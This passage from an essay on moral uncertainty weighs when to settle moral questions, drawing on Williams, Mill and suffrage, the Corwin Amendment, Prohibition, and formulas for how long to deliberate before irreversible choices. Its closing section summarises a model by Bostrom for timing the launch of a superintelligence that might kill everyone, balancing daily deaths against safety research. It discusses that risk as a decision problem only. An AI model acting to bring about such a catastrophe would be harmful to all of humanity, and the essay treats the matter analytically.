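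Playing safe on every issue doesn't work either, because a country may be fighting too many foreign wars or too few, and money spent on protecting the environment can't also feed the hungry. Williams therefore wants society to speed up intellectual progress of all kinds, and thinks this could justify sacrifices as large as those made in wartime, such as lower living standards and less privacy. He admits that some of these sacrifices might themselves turn out to be wrong.

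Williams's argument favours whatever finds the mistake soonest, whether human research or better AI. Someone who expected AI to find it first could accept that argument and still agree with Bostrom that philosophers should work on making competent successors more likely.

Williams also recommends preparations that would be useful whoever finds the mistake. A society that discovered it had to stop eating meat would need to retrain about half a million American meat workers, and it could do so sooner if it had savings. If private cars turned out to be unacceptable, it would have to rebuild car-dependent towns almost completely. A society that leaves its moral questions to AI has even more reason to prepare, because it plans to keep acting on its present views until it gets an answer.

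### From an argument to a law

A correct argument in a journal doesn't stop anyone from doing harm. In Williams's example, a philosopher may know that it is wrong to kill conscious beings needlessly, a scientist may know that dolphins are conscious, and an engineer may know how to make nets that spare them. Dolphins keep dying until someone combines this knowledge and convinces the fishermen or the legislators who regulate fishing.

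A moral argument can take a lifetime to change the law. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord cite John Stuart Mill's influence on the women's suffrage movement as evidence that moral philosophy changes the world. In 1867 Mill, then a member of Parliament, proposed that women should vote on the same terms as men, and lost by 196 votes to 73. He published *The Subjection of Women* two years later. Parliament gave the vote to some women over 30 in 1918 and to women on the same terms as men in 1928, 61 years after Mill's proposal.

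The pace varied by country, and women in New Zealand had the vote by 1893. Acceptance was slow in Britain even though the arguments were already available. Mary Wollstonecraft had published *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* 75 years before Mill's speech. In 1900, more campaigning would probably have helped more than more philosophy, so slow acceptance is partly a reason to start work on persuasion and institutions early.

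If a harm is ongoing, slow acceptance of an answer doesn't by itself strengthen the case for starting now. If people take six years to act on the answer, a study that finishes in year 2 ends the harm in year 8, and a tool that produces the answer in year 5.1 ends it in year 11.1. The study ends the harm 3.1 years sooner, just as it would if people acted immediately.

Acceptance time can be decisive when the decision has a fixed date. Suppose a parliament will vote in year 10 on a law that it doesn't expect to reopen. Campolo's condition for postponing research then needs another term:

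date the tool arrives + time the research takes with it + time people take to accept the result < date of the decision

If the answer takes six years to be accepted, someone must have it by year 4. The two-year study finishes two years before that deadline. The tool would miss the deadline, even though it would produce an answer almost five years before the vote.

### When a late answer has no use

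A late answer usually still improves the decisions made after it. Lock-in removes that benefit because later discoveries can no longer reverse the decision. If the foundation were going to give away $100 million in a single irrevocable gift in year 4, the two-year study would be worth $10 million, by the same calculation as before. The tool's answer would be worth nothing because it would arrive in year 5.1, after the gift.

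MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord describe a similar case involving one person, Sophie, who can become a lawyer and improve the lives of 22 relatives or become an aid worker and save 100 strangers. She is 95% sure that helping her family is a hundred times as important as helping strangers, and thinks there is a 5% chance that strangers matter equally. On their numbers, she should be willing to spend up to 16 of her 40 working years studying ethics if that would settle the question for certain.

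If an AI could settle the moral question for her in year 10 of her career, and she could still change jobs then, she would lose only a quarter of what the answer was worth at the start. If by then she had a mortgage and relatives who depended on her salary, she might lose all of it.

Williams's political example is the Corwin Amendment, which the United States Congress passed in 1861. It would have stopped the federal government from ever abolishing slavery and prevented later amendments from changing this, but too few states ratified it. Congress was trying to avert a civil war, but Williams thinks even supporters of slavery should have opposed the amendment, since they might have been wrong.

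This case also shows the danger in hurrying. The members of Congress who voted for the amendment had a terrible answer to the moral question. Prohibition is a milder example. The Eighteenth Amendment wrote a ban on alcohol into the Constitution instead of just giving Congress the power to ban it. A later majority that had seen the results could not end the ban by an ordinary vote, and it lasted from 1920 to 1933.

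### Hurry the answer or postpone the decision?

When a permanent decision is approaching, people can try to answer the moral question faster or try to delay the decision. Suppose a law's effects will last 200 years. A hurried inquiry has a 70% chance of finding the right version, and one that takes 20 years has a 95% chance. A year under the right law counts as one good year, a year under the wrong law as none, and a year under a stopgap compromise as half.

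| What people do | Good years out of 200, on average |
|---|---|
| Choose permanently between two versions by tossing a coin | 100 |
| Hurry, then choose permanently | 140 |
| Use the compromise for 20 years, then choose | 181 |
| Hurry, adopt the result for 20 years, then choose again | 185 |

Hurrying is much better than guessing, so it makes sense if nobody can move the date. But postponing the permanent decision is better still, even if that means 20 years of compromise. MacAskill and Moorhouse's proposal to hold off on settling other star systems rests on this reasoning, which is related to the option value of a research project that one can still abandon.

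The best plan combines a quick answer with a law that expires. Williams recommends such sunset clauses because they let people who have lived under a policy decide whether to keep it. But its advantage is small. If the temporary law has more than about a 9% chance of staying in force through inertia, the compromise is better, provided it does not become permanent in the same way.

### How long should someone think before an irreversible choice?

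The table takes 20 years of thinking as given. To find the best length, suppose someone has a 50% chance of choosing correctly today and could reach 95% if she thought forever. Every ten years of thought closes half of the remaining gap, so her learning rate, k, is 0.0693 a year:

chance of being right after t years = 95% − 45% × e^(−kt)

First suppose that thinking costs her only her salary of $50,000 a year, and that she wins $1 million if she is right and loses $1 million if she is wrong. She should think for a little over three years, after which another year would raise her expected winnings by less than the $50,000 it costs. If she can win or lose only $100,000, she shouldn't spend any time thinking.

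The result changes if delay instead postpones something that grows, such as an investment or a new settlement. Let it grow at a continuous rate r from the day she chooses. The expected payoff is then proportional to (1 − e^(−kt)) × e^(−rt), which is largest at:

best thinking time = (1/k) × ln(1 + k/r)

The amount at stake cancels out of the formula, because doubling it doubles both the benefit of another year's thought and the loss from waiting that year. How long she should think depends only on her learning rate and the growth rate. She should think for 12.5 years if growth is 5% a year, three years if it is 30%, and one year if it is 100%.

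It would be easy to conclude that the stakes don't matter, but this is true only of their overall size. The formula assumes that a wrong choice loses exactly as much as a right choice gains. Changing that assumption gives very different answers:

| Loss from a wrong choice | Best thinking time at 5% growth | At 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 years | 0 |
| As much as a right choice gains | 12.5 years | 3.0 years |
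| Nine times as much | 44.2 years | 34.7 years |

The third row applies to choices that could end in disaster, and growth makes much less difference there. She shouldn't act until she is at least 90% sure, which takes almost 32 years at her learning rate.

She should also spend less time thinking if she is already likely to be right. If she has a 70% chance of being right today, and a wrong choice again loses as much as a right one gains, the best thinking time at 5% growth falls from 12.5 years to about four. At 30% growth she should act at once. People who feel sure of their moral views will therefore see little reason to wait, though they may be the very people who should wait.

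Accelerating growth doesn't justify more thinking either, although delay loses little at first. With steady growth of 8% a year, the best length of time to spend thinking is nine years. If growth starts at 8% and accelerates so sharply that it would become infinite in year 21, the best length is 6.7 years, because each further year of thought loses more than the last.

Suppose that better AI lets her learn ten times as fast from year 5. With 5% growth and equal gains and losses, she should choose in year 8.4, when she has a 92% chance of being right. Without AI, she would choose in year 12.5, with a 76% chance. If she doesn't think about the question at all before the AI arrives, she reaches the same 92% in year 8.9. Five years of her own work bring the choice forward by only six months, so she loses little by waiting, provided nobody forces her to choose before the AI has helped.

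Sometimes the main loss from delay is lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when to launch a superintelligence that might kill everyone but might also cure ageing and disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he weighs these deaths against the safety research that a delay would allow.

In his simplest model with safety progress, people have an average of 40 years left, so about 2.5% of them die each year. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% today and safety research removes a tenth of it each year. Waiting a year would reduce the risk by two percentage points, roughly the share of people who would die before they could benefit. His formula gives a best wait of about eight months, or about nine years if the risk starts at 50%.

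In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, and a note to a posted version warns readers not to fixate on the numbers. If people who would live in later centuries also count, extinction is a far greater loss and the best wait could be much longer. How much is lost by waiting therefore depends partly on population ethics, a subject people might want to leave to AI.
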